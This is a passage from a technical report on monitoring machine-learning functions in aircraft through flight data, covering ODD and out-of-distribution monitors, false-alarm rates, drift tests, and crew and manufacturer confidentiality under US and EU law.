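The nearest existing practice is the review of terrain and collision warnings, although the systems that issue them use conventional software. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. A warning is false if faulty data or equipment caused it, and a nuisance if the system worked as designed but the aircraft was safe. Analysts can check a terrain warning after the flight by comparing the recorded path with a map. Collision warnings are harder to check because the other aircraft has moved on.

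IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) recommends that airlines with FDM automatically flag every flight with a terrain warning. The most serious warnings are rare enough for people to review individually. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a UK Civil Aviation Authority study that estimated about 26 hard warnings, the most urgent kind, per million flights. FDM records for the year to March 2006 contained 54 hard warnings, of which the authority judged 12 genuine. That is 3.5 other warnings for each genuine one, compared with about seven in the study overall. The authority feared that unnecessary warnings would slow pilots' reactions, although crews had responded promptly to all 12 genuine ones.

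Investigators need more than ordinary flight data to find the cause of false warnings. In *Indispensable Upgrades*, Bateman (2008) criticised a US study of unwanted terrain warnings because its flight data did not include the warning unit's software version, database version or position source. Bateman, Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety technologies, argued that outdated software and the lack of a direct GPS signal caused many of the warnings. Aircraft equipped as he recommended had fewer than one unwanted warning per 20,000 flights.

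His company had an interest in selling upgrades, but it also had the missing data. Since 1995, the warning unit's own memory has stored data from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it, along with the software and database versions. By 2012 Honeywell had data from more than 18 million flights. In Ishihara's analysis, 57 per cent of the alerts for unsafe terrain clearance were false, mainly because of wrong radio altimeter readings or failed landing gear and flap switches. For the alerts that rely on the stored map, IATA's breakdown of the Honeywell data attributes 44 per cent to a runway missing from the database and 13 per cent to an error in the aircraft's calculated position. Most of these faults were in the inputs and databases. The same faults could make a learned function's output wrong, so an analyst should rule them out before suspecting the model.

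Darby (2012) reports in *Thai Score* that Thai Airways' safety data showed an increase in false terrain warnings in the first quarter of 2011. Comparing airports can help explain such warnings. ICAO published a ranking of airports by terrain alerts, which had low-risk alerts just after take-off at the top and linked many nuisance alerts to old software. EASA's collection recommends that operators map repeated warnings and share their conclusions with the equipment maker, which can then adjust the warning limits.

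Such adjustments involve a trade-off. RTCA (2024), an American standards body, asked its terrain warning committee whether a warning of early descent could become more sensitive to wrongly set altimeters without causing more nuisance alerts. The collision avoidance system TCAS may also react unnecessarily to aircraft that controllers are keeping safely apart, so Olszta and Olson examined how 36,689 TCAS instructions from five busy terminal areas related to the vertical distance between aircraft.

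Missed warnings are harder to find because Honeywell's unit saves data mainly when it gives an alert, so a missed warning leaves no entry. Bateman describes one that came to light because the aircraft hit power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway in 2006. The aircraft had old software and no direct GPS signal. He estimated that newer software and a direct GPS signal would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' notice.

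Analysts can also mistake a genuine warning for a false one. According to *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings*, a letter published by Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, many FDM providers were dismissing terrain warnings as faults without justification. If a developer retrained a learned function on warnings mislabelled in this way, the next version could learn not to warn in dangerous situations. An airline should therefore keep the evidence for each label and mark doubtful cases as unresolved.

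## Detecting inputs the function was not designed for

A recording may show that the function received an input it was not designed for, even when an analyst cannot tell whether the output was wrong. This check does not depend on another aircraft's transponder or on how the crew braked. Software can compare the conditions of a flight with the written operational design domain (ODD), much as it compares a descent rate with a limit. It can also score how far the input itself differs from the development data, which is the method images require.

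Under EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should design a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, and should record the monitor's results. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper in June and took comments on it until 12 August.

### Comparing a flight with the written limits

An ODD is a set of statements that include or exclude operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a table for this purpose, in which each statement gives an attribute and its permitted range. For an overrun alert, the statements might include runways between 1,500 and 4,000 metres long and exclude ice. (These limits and those in the next paragraph are invented.)

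Checking each parameter's range separately can miss inputs outside the ODD, because EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. If the ODD permits tailwinds of up to 15 knots on a dry runway but only 10 knots on a wet one, a landing on a wet runway with a 12-knot tailwind is outside it, even though the ODD permits wet runways and, on dry runways, 12-knot tailwinds.

A learned function can also have narrower limits than the aircraft. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone with a camera that detects people on a landing site. The drone could operate at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the detector's operational design domain covered only 20 to 50 metres and up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

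Some of the conditions in an ODD are missing from flight data, so the analyst has to get them elsewhere.

| Condition | Source after the flight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, flap setting, altitude | Recorded parameters | Sensor and decoding errors |
| Height above ground | Recorded position and a terrain map | Errors in the map or position |
| Daylight | Sun's elevation, calculated from time and position | Does not show glare or shadow |
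| Visibility | Airport weather report | May describe a different place or time |
| Runway condition | Airport's runway report | The surface may have changed since |
| Clean lens | Sharpness of the images, if recorded | Haze also reduces sharpness |

Monitoring the overrun alert's inputs is mostly ordinary exceedance detection with a runway report added. For the traffic detector, an airline could check altitude and daylight from existing recordings, but it could check visibility only roughly, because a weather report from an airport 30 km away does not show whether the aircraft flew through a patch of haze.

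An analyst would count each exit from the operational design domain (ODD) as an event, not a malfunction. If 4 per cent of landings at one airport are outside the ODD, crews there regularly land without an alert they can rely on. The airline can then change its procedures or ask the developer to extend the ODD.

In the drone trial, the network performed much better within such limits. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 images, chosen at random from 6,993 that they had recorded on 12 flights. Across all the labelled images, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins that stood in for people. When the researchers kept only images within the ODD limits for altitude, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 96 and 87 per cent. However, the violations were large. Half of the flights broke the limits by design, for example at 80 metres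 or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the result is little evidence of how small violations, such as flying at 52 metres, affect performance.

A flight within all the limits may still be unlike anything in the development data. Stefani (2026) describes a gap between listing what an ODD contains and showing that developers have covered it. The gap grows quickly with the number of parameters. If an ODD has ten parameters and developers divide each into five ranges, there are about 9.8 million combinations (5^10). A million examples would leave at least 89 per cent of them empty. Many of these combinations are rare or impossible, but an analyst who checks only the limits cannot identify the possible ones that developers never tested.

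### Scoring the input itself

The overrun alert receives perhaps a dozen numbers, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can set limits for them. An image contains millions of numbers, and engineers can't set a useful limit for the brightness of a single pixel. EASA notes that high-dimensional applications such as computer vision need some parameters defined by meaning, such as the kind of weather in the scene. It also suggests using measurable image properties, including brightness, contrast and blur.

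Torens and colleagues measured four such properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the share of pixels on edges. To imitate a faulty camera, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for one flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge share stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on flights within the ODD, so a simple limit on it would have separated the two cases completely.

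Such properties describe the quality of an image better than its content. An out-of-distribution detector can instead use the network's internal features. As an image passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, and the later lists represent patterns that the network uses for its task, such as runway markings. Engineers can build a detector from one of these lists, *z*, in four steps.

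First, they run the development images through the network and store *z* for each. They then calculate the mean *μ* of these lists and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image, the software calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Finally, the engineers choose a threshold. If 5 per cent of the ordinary images they have set aside score above it, the false-alarm rate for similar images is 5 per cent.

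The covariance makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. An image with values of 2 and 2 has a squared distance of 4.2. An image with values of 2 and −2 is just as far from the mean in ordinary straight-line distance, but its squared distance is 80. If the features are normally distributed, 95 per cent of ordinary images fall below 6.0, so the detector accepts the first image and flags the second.

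The detector can miss a single odd value among many features, as software does when it compares whole flights. With 384 independent features, the detector usually accepts an image in which one feature is six standard deviations from its mean.

The choice of ordinary images for setting the threshold matters too. Images of the same runway are very similar, so a random split puts near-copies in both groups and makes new images look more familiar than they will in service. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by keeping all images of each runway in the same group.

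They also list the main alternatives, which differ in what they measure.

| Method | What raises an alarm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The features are far from the closest development examples | Needs a stored set of examples |
| Box monitor | A feature is outside the range seen in correct detections | Ignores many unusual combinations within the range |
| Confidence or energy score | The network's output scores are weak | Networks can be confident and wrong |
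| Autoencoder | A second network reconstructs the image poorly | May reconstruct unfamiliar images well |
| Ensemble | Several networks disagree | Needs more computing, and the networks may share an error |

Researchers use different names for these detectors. Dario and colleagues reserve "out-of-distribution" for detectors that look only at the input. They call methods based on features or outputs "out-of-model-scope" monitors, because an odd feature may result from how the network interprets an ordinary image. By their definition, the Mahalanobis detector above is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although much of the literature calls it an out-of-distribution detector.

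### Experiments with runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that locates a runway in an image. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against an approach cone, which allowed, for example, up to 10 degrees of bank. The image monitor flagged extreme values of the four properties that Torens and colleagues had used. The third, a box monitor, checked the network's last layer. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the researchers had used in training.

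The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The researchers reported correct and wrong rejections as shares of all images. The table converts these into the share of the network's errors that each monitor caught and the share of correctly handled images that it rejected.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
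|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Box | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The box monitor did best, probably because the researchers had built it from the network's correct detections. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images and caught 48 per cent of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent. The network was wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that all three accepted. The researchers concluded that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

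They then degraded the images. An unusual input need not cause an error. In strong fog, the network still handled 71 per cent of the images correctly, but the image-property monitor rejected 95 per cent of the foggy images. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of the images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network's error rate almost doubled, to 39 per cent, but the image-property monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without the blur.

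Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to check more directly whether a network that locates runway corners had found what it needed. They broke the network's internal features down into 512 recurring patterns, many of which corresponded to visible things such as threshold markings and tarmac edges. Their monitor checks which patterns are present, and one version needs only about 34 of them. If too few are present, the system should discard the result.

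This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal image gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen abnormal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The abnormal images were crops of runway pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the researchers had used similar crops to fit the monitor. The result therefore shows that the monitor can detect when the corners are missing, but not that it can detect when the network has misplaced a visible corner by ten pixels, which is the kind of error that would mislead a landing system.

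The results of these experiments apply only partly to the traffic detector. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* covered out-of-distribution detection for such a detector, but the rates above come from tests on runways, which are larger and always in a predictable place. An aircraft ten pixels across fills about 0.005 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 image. A monitor that scores the whole image could reveal haze or a dirty lens, but a single unfamiliar aircraft would hardly change the score.

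### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if unusual images are rare. Assume that 1 image in 10,000 is truly unusual and that the detector catches 95 per cent of these, with false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary images. A million images then give:

- 100 unusual images, of which the detector flags 95
- 999,900 ordinary images, of which it flags 49,995

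Of the 50,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 500. The 216,000 images from a two-hour flight would produce about 10,800 false alarms, too many for anyone to review.

These rates are optimistic. If the scores of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 80 per cent of abnormal images at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 95 per cent of abnormal images would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real.

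### Pooling images into flights

An airline can judge images in runs rather than one at a time, because an unusual sight, such as a strange cloud or a row of balloons, usually stays in view for some time. If false alarms were independent from one image to the next, the software could report an event only after five flagged images in a row. The chance of five consecutive false alarms would be 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million, which gives less than one false event in ten flights. A truly unusual scene that lasted ten seconds would almost certainly still raise an alarm.

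False alarms are not independent, however. If a slightly unusual cloud raises a false alarm in one image, it will probably do so in the next 100. In the extreme case, all images within a ten-second scene get the same score. A two-hour flight then has 720 scenes, 36 of which raise a false alarm, and requiring five flagged images in a row removes none of them.

The airline could raise the threshold until only 5 per cent of ordinary flights contain a false alarm, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.007 per cent per scene. With the same bell curves, the detector would then catch only 30 per cent of unusual scenes instead of 95. About 7 per cent of flights would contain an unusual scene, as would roughly a third of the flagged flights. Reviewing the flagged flights is realistic, unlike reviewing 10,800 images per flight.

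Real images lie between these two cases. Pooling averages out random noise in the scores, but it cannot make a weak detector recognise unfamiliar content or remove false alarms that have a lasting cause.

### Comparing a month of flights with the development data

If the inputs change gradually, each flight may still look ordinary. An analyst can detect the change by comparing a month of flights with the development data using a two-sample test, which estimates how likely the observed difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

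For a single number, such as the wind along the runway, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every wind speed, the software calculates the share of landings at or below that speed in each data set, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With *n* landings in service and *m* in the development data, chance alone produces a gap larger than the following limit about 5 per cent of the time:

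1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

The fleet of 15 aircraft in the earlier example makes 2,250 landings a month. If the development data contain 20,000 landings, the limit is 0.03, so a gap of more than three percentage points counts as a change.

This kind of monitoring suits the overrun alert. In the example of the new winter destinations, the share of landings on slippery runways rose from 2 to 10 per cent. Out of 2,250 landings, the airline would expect 45 on slippery runways at the old rate and get 225. Even allowing for a stormy month, the airline could recognise this change sooner than the rise in the error rate, which took two months to detect and required knowing which predictions were wrong.

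Image data need an extra step, because the test compares one number at a time. The simplest method is to compare the distribution of the detector's scores, and another is to train a classifier to tell development images from service images. If the classifier does better than chance on images not used to train it, the two sets differ. Neither method requires the airline to keep all the video. A list of 384 features in four-byte numbers takes 1.5 kilobytes, so storing one list a second would add 11 megabytes to the data from a two-hour flight. But after an update to the network, the engineers would have to recalculate the features of the development images, and they could not compare old and new service data unless they had kept the images.

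A two-sample test avoids the large number of false alarms because it gives one result a month instead of one per image. But it cannot find rare inputs. If 1 image in 10,000 is unusual, the gap in the scores is at most 0.0001, and an analyst would need at least 185 million independent images to distinguish it from chance. Images from the same flight are far from independent, so in practice the analyst would need even more.

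In a large fleet, there may be enough flights for a statistical test to detect differences too small to matter. Developers may also deliberately collect more data from rare conditions than an airline would, so the airline's data will differ from the development data from the first day. It therefore makes sense to act on the size of a difference rather than its statistical significance alone, and to compare each month with the same month of the previous year as well as with the development data. As with event rates, testing many parameters at once adds false alarms.

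A shift in the inputs also does not show whether the function performs worse, and the function can perform worse without such a shift. If rubber builds up on a runway and nobody updates the runway report, an overrun alert receives the same position, speed and reported condition as before, but the aircraft takes longer to stop than the alert predicts. Only a check of the output, such as a comparison with the measured deceleration, can reveal this error.

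### On board and on the ground

A monitor on the aircraft has to act while the crew can still respond. With a glider 1 km ahead and a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the pilot has ten seconds. The monitor must therefore work with the data on board and little computing. In the drone design by Torens and colleagues, a safety switch uses the network's output only if the ODD and image monitors both accept the input. Otherwise a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many images the monitors have rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the picture and can look for people in it or decide to abort the flight.

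Each false alarm on board takes the function away from the crew. If the monitor switches the function off and on every few seconds, the switching also distracts them. Torens and colleagues advise designers to avoid this and to reduce functions gradually. For an overrun alert, a check before the approach is most useful, because a crew that learns early that the runway is outside the operational design domain can calculate the landing distance in the usual way.

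Analysis on the ground can use slower detectors, later weather reports and data from other aircraft that landed on the same runway. A false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, so the airline can use a lower threshold than the detector on board. But the results come too late for the flight concerned. If the airline takes the 22 days that EASA's guidance allows for processing, the fleet of 15 aircraft will have made another 1,650 flights.

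The two can be checked against each other if the aircraft records the on-board monitor's status. Suppose the monitor accepted every image on a flight, but weather reports along the route put the visibility at 3 km, below the 5 km minimum in the detector's ODD. Either the reports did not apply to the aircraft's position or the monitor missed the haze, and saved images could show which. If people label a sample of the rejected images and find that the network handled nearly all of them correctly, as it did with most of the foggy runways, the developer has evidence for widening the limits.

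## Confidential review and protection from punishment

Flight data that reveal a faulty runway overrun alert also show how hard the crew braked and whether they ignored a warning. Pilots' unions generally accept such monitoring only if the airline promises not to punish crews for what the data show. Agreements between airlines and unions limit who can see the data, and laws add protection against regulators and public disclosure. These protections are meant for pilots, so they only partly suit a learned function and the company that makes it.

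### Why airlines promise not to punish

The usual reason for protecting people who report mistakes is that they would otherwise keep quiet. This reason applies only partly to flight data monitoring (FDM), because a pilot cannot leave a hard landing out of the recording. Airlines have other reasons for promising pilots this protection.

In the United States, the main reason for protecting crews from punishment is that programmes are voluntary and need the consent of airlines and pilots. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the regulation that protects the data from use in enforcement, records that airlines and pilots' associations refused to continue without such protection. Airlines also need crews to explain what cannot be learned from the recording, and Sassofia (2016), an aviation training company, points out that pilots are as reluctant as anyone else to incriminate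 themselves. Punishment could also give crews a stronger reason to avoid events at the expense of following procedures.

The evidence for these reasons is mostly testimony. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), an order first issued in 2003, found that public disclosure would discourage airlines from sharing data. It cited the industry's concerns and noted that airlines had not let even aggregate data leave their premises. This is good evidence that fear of disclosure limits the data regulators receive, but it does not show whether pilots fly or report differently at an airline that punishes them.

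### From a recorded event to a call

The sample programme in the FAA's 2004 circular starts with a policy, endorsed by senior management, that no pilot will face discipline because of data from the programme. The airline puts this in an agreement with the pilots' association, or in a company policy if there is no association.

When the data arrive, software hides anything that could identify the crew, including the flight number and date, which anyone with the duty roster could use to look up the names. The gatekeeper, usually a line captain chosen by the pilots' association, can restore this information for a limited time. The gatekeeper also manages the passwords, makes any calls to crews, and must agree before anyone follows up an event with a pilot. A monitoring team of pilots' representatives and airline staff reviews the events and recommends corrective action.

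In this invented example, a crew receives an overrun alert 200 feet above a wet runway, lands anyway and stops 60 metres from the end. The dates below are also invented, but the procedure follows the FAA's sample.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft lands |
| 6 | Maintenance staff remove the memory card and send it to the safety office |
| 8 (Monday) | The card arrives; software hides the crew's identity and flags the event |
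| 10 | An analyst confirms that speed, position and deceleration agree, so the event is valid |
| 11 | The monitoring team asks why the crew continued, and the gatekeeper agrees to a call |
| 12 | The gatekeeper looks up the crew and telephones the captain |
| 17 | Seven working days after the card arrived, the airline permanently removes the identifying data |

The captain might explain that the same alert had sounded on two earlier landings at this airport, both times with plenty of runway left, so the crew assumed it was wrong again. The gatekeeper passes this on without the captain's name. The monitoring team now has a reason to check the alert's runway data for that airport, which the recording of one landing could not have given it. If the recording had also shown that the aircraft needed an inspection, the programme manager would have told the maintenance department immediately, without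 needing to know who was flying.

The deadline protects the crew but leaves later questions unanswered. European guidance relies more on restricting access. In its December 2025 revision, EASA asks airlines to keep at least 80 per cent of their raw or decoded flight data for two years so that they can study long-term trends and test new event definitions. During the consultation, a commenter argued that processing flights quickly could make it harder to protect crews at small offshore helicopter operators. EASA replied that delay is not necessary, because the purpose of protection is to prevent punishment and uncontrolled circulation of the data, and rules on access can do that.

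European reviews can also be slower. For offshore helicopters, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2025) sets a target of validating 80 per cent of significant events within 15 days of detection. If an operator also takes the permitted 22 days to process the data, it could call the crew 37 days after the flight, when they may no longer remember the approach.

### American law

Fears of enforcement, public disclosure and civil lawsuits held back early American programmes. The law now deals fairly well with the first two, but much less well with lawsuits.

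The enforcement rule is section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In its July 2000 proposal, the FAA offered protection only from "punitive" action and kept the right to use the data for "remedial" action. Airlines and pilots' groups objected that remedial use would destroy the purpose of the programmes. They pointed out that Congress had directed the agency to protect airlines and their employees from enforcement except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA dropped the distinction. Under the final rule, which took effect in November 2001, the agency will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the operator or its employees unless the act was criminal or deliberate.

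The rule does not define "deliberate", which could matter for learned alerts. The captain in the example heard the alert but chose to land, believing it was safe to do so. In ordinary language, that choice was deliberate. If pilots learn from experience that an alert is often wrong, they will sometimes ignore it on purpose. They need to know in advance whether the exception covers this.

The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. For example, if aggregate data show many unstable approaches at one airport, the agency can send inspectors there and act on what they see. It can also withdraw its approval of a programme if the airline fails to correct a safety problem that the data reveal. The airline loses protection for data it collects after the withdrawal.

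Part 193 of the same title allows the FAA to designate voluntarily submitted safety information as protected from public disclosure. The FAA's order does this for flight data, aggregate data, the identities of pilots and airlines, and the corrective actions that airlines report. The agency may still publish summaries that name no pilot or airline, to explain a rule change or to warn others of a problem they need to correct. It may also release information to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts. In 2012, Congress added a separate ban on disclosure in section 44735 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, and in 2024 it extended the ban to other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA. The ban does not limit the National Transportation Safety Board's powers to investigate accidents.

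These laws restrict what the government does with the data. They do not stop an airline from disciplining pilots, which is why the agreement with the union matters so much. Section 44735 also does not prevent a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy of the data in a lawsuit.

American courts have disagreed about whether airline safety reports are privileged. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for reports that pilots had made under the airline's safety programme. In 2008, in litigation over the 2006 Comair crash at Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to do so for Comair's reports. Both cases concerned written reports rather than flight data, but the second shows that an airline cannot guarantee confidentiality in court.

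### European law

EU operator rules require airlines to keep their FDM programmes non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. The United Kingdom has kept this wording in UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*. Under European guidance, each airline should also agree with its crews' representatives on a written procedure to prevent disclosure of crew identity. The procedure states who may see identified data, how the airline contacts a crew and when it may reveal their identity. The guidance in force until December 2027 lists gross negligence and a significant continuing safety concern as the two grounds for revealing it.

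The revised guidance aligns this procedure with Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on reporting safety occurrences. The regulation bars employers from penalising staff who report an occurrence or are mentioned in a report. It makes an exception for wilful misconduct, and another for a severe and obvious disregard of risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. States may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through such reports, but national criminal law still applies.

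The second European exception does not cover every deliberate choice. A crew who land despite an alert that they have good reason to distrust have not obviously disregarded a risk. If they had seen standing water on the runway and knew that the alert was usually right, it would be easier to argue that the exception applied. Whether it applies therefore depends partly on how reliable the alert has been and what the airline has told its crews about it.

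During the consultation on the 2025 revision, small operators objected that everyone involved in their operations inevitably sees data that identifies crews. EASA answered that even a company with few pilots should restrict access to people it has specifically authorised. It added that a procedure for protecting crew identity had been required for more than ten years, with very few reported difficulties in reaching agreement. This suggests that airlines and pilots can agree on the wording, but it is weak evidence of how often airlines later break the agreement. The new guidance makes the procedure part of the airline's internal compliance checks. It also recommends protecting crews' identity when the airline uses the data for purposes other than FDM.

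Airlines may have to renegotiate existing agreements to meet the new guidance, which is one reason EASA delayed it for two years. An airline that plans to monitor a learned function could include the function's data in those negotiations.

### The crew in a learned function's data

A machine learning model needs no protection from punishment, and a gatekeeper cannot interview it. Engineers should permanently keep its version, inputs and outputs, because they may need to rerun it years later. But these data also describe the crew. Records of responses to an overrun alert could be used to rank pilots by how often they ignore it, and recordings from the traffic detector could show whether a pilot turned away from a glider.

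American protection covers only data collected under an FAA-approved programme, and the airline's plan must identify those data. An airline that starts recording predicted stopping points should therefore add them to its plan. If the manufacturer collects the same predictions through its own wireless link, outside the programme, section 13.401 does not protect them. European guidance already covers access by engineers. As Sassofia quotes it, an airline that provides data for airworthiness or maintenance should have a procedure to prevent disclosure of the crew's identity.

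Removing identifying details from records is harder for a learned function, because engineers need information that also identifies the flight. To judge an overrun alert, they need to know the runway's condition at landing, which they can find only if they know the airport and time. The airline can look up the runway condition and weather, attach them to the record and then delete the date.

Even this may not keep the crew anonymous. The fleet of 15 aircraft in the earlier examples makes about 2,250 landings a month. If these are divided evenly among 36 airports, each receives about 62. If 10 per cent are on slippery runways, each airport has about six such landings a month, and perhaps only one of them produced an alert. Anyone with the airline's schedule and the weather reports could then identify the flight from a record that gives the airport, month, runway condition and alert. The airline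 could replace the airport's name with the runway's length and slope before sharing the record, but the manufacturer might then be unable to find an error in its runway database. In that case, a small group of engineers could study the full record at the airline under the same access rules as the monitoring team.

Time limits on contacting crews are another difficulty. The airline in the earlier example needed two months to detect a doubled error rate. By then, under the FAA's sample plan, it could no longer ask most of the crews what they had seen. Instead, within the usual time limit, the gatekeeper could call every crew that received an overrun alert and store their accounts without names. If 1 landing in 1,000 produces an alert, the gatekeeper would make two or three calls a month for this fleet.

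The traffic detector may have no gatekeeper, and the registration of a privately owned light aircraft may be enough to identify its pilot. The American rule can protect any aircraft operator with an approved programme, but a private owner is unlikely to set one up. A programme for such an aircraft would also be voluntary in Europe, and EASA decided not to apply its new conditions to voluntary programmes because they might discourage operators from starting one. A company that collects images from these pilots would have to write its own promise not to use the images against them, for example in a dispute over who caused a collision.

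### The case for protecting manufacturers

A manufacturer that monitors its function after approval creates evidence against itself. If its engineers find that an overrun alert is too optimistic on wet runways, and an aircraft later runs off a wet runway, a plaintiff can use the finding to show that the company knew of the danger. The airline is also exposed to liability if it received the finding and kept using the alert. The FAA's sample plan has airlines keep flight data for as long as they need them for warranty claims against manufacturers, so a manufacturer cannot assume that its customers will use the data only for safety.

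This exposure could discourage companies from looking for errors. The manufacturer decides which internal values the recorder can receive, unless a regulator specifies them. The manufacturer can also leave a suspicious case unexamined or classify a doubtful alert as correct. Regulators can order a company to record certain data, but they cannot as easily make its engineers examine the data closely. Protection might encourage the company to search more thoroughly and to share what it finds with competitors whose functions may fail in the same way.

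Penalties could also distort how manufacturers design the product. If a regulator fined manufacturers for every false overrun alert, they could avoid fines by making the alert less sensitive. The alert would then miss more landings when the aircraft really was running out of runway, and these misses are harder to count than false alerts. This resembles the concern about pilots who fly to avoid events.

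American law already provides some of this protection. In 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to give employees a confidential way to report hazards and to send the FAA summaries of the reports. The U.S. Code bars the FAA from publishing these summaries. Since 2024 the ban has also covered information submitted in connection with a safety management system (an organisation's formal process for finding and controlling risks), even where regulations require the system. The ban would appear to cover findings about a machine learning model that a manufacturer sends the FAA as part of such a system. But it does not prevent the FAA from acting on those findings, and the enforcement protection in section 13.401 applies only to aircraft operators and their employees.

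### The case against

When a pilot makes an honest mistake in landing, it affects one flight, and talking to the pilot may help to prevent another, but a defect in a fixed model affects every aircraft that carries it until the company corrects it. During that time the company continues to sell the product and can weigh the cost of a correction against the chance of an accident. Liability makes delay more expensive, so removing it would weaken the company's incentive to correct the defect promptly.

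Keeping findings between the manufacturer and the regulator would also leave users unable to protect themselves. An airline that knows its overrun alert is unreliable on wet runways can tell crews to calculate the landing distance in the usual way. A private pilot who knows that the traffic detector misses gliders against cloud can search the sky more carefully. The existing compromise, publishing findings without the company's name, does not work well for new technology. If only one company sells a certified camera-based detector, any useful description of the defect identifies the company. Under the U.S. Code's definition, information is de-identified only if nothing in it is likely to reveal who submitted it.

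A company could also use protection to hide unrelated evidence. When the FAA drafted its order on flight data, a commenter asked it to cover any other data that airlines submitted with the flight data. The FAA refused, partly because an operator could then protect other information by including it in the same submission. Similarly, if the law protected everything a manufacturer labelled as monitoring, the manufacturer could send the regulator an embarrassing test report from before approval together with new flight data and then claim that the report was confidential.

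Regulators also have less need to offer protection in return for cooperation than they did with American airlines, which could have stopped their voluntary programmes. A manufacturer needs approval to sell its function, and the regulator can make recording and analysis a condition of that approval. This condition is effective against companies that refuse to collect data, but less effective against engineers who collect everything required and interpret it too favourably.

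### Protecting people without hiding defects

The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if the law treats people, data and defects differently. An engineer who mislabelled training images or overlooked a rare runway condition may have made the same kind of honest mistake as a pilot. Regulation 376/2014 already covers people who design and manufacture aircraft equipment as well as crews, so protecting the engineer needs no new principle. A confirmed defect is different because other people need to know about it to stay safe. The table shows a proposed division along these lines.

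| Information | Regulator | Airlines and pilots who use the function | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of crews and engineers | Only in cases of serious misconduct | No | No |
| Raw flight data and model internals | On request, without crew names | Data from their own flights | No |
| Suspected error under investigation | Yes | If they can reduce the risk meanwhile | No |
| Confirmed defect and the conditions in which it occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

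This would not make the company immune from lawsuits, because a court could still find that a defect in its product caused an accident. It is harder to decide whether a plaintiff should see the engineers' early suspicions, most of which will prove wrong. A limited privilege for these suspicions could encourage engineers to write them down. The privilege would need to end once they confirmed a defect, and it would also need a deadline, because the company might otherwise delay confirmation.

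Under the American rule, an airline that fails to act on what its data show can lose approval of its programme, which ends protection for data it collects later. This penalty would be too weak for a manufacturer, because the most damaging evidence is the record of what it already knew. A manufacturer that leaves a confirmed defect uncorrected should therefore also lose protection for its earlier findings about that defect.

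## What the record of flight data monitoring shows

Airlines pay for flight data monitoring (FDM) and negotiate its confidentiality rules because they expect it to prevent accidents. There is good evidence that monitoring uncovers problems and that airlines correct some of them. The evidence that this makes accidents rarer is much weaker. In some cases, recordings showed a dangerous practice long before an accident, but no one stopped the practice.

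### Corrections that airlines credit to monitoring

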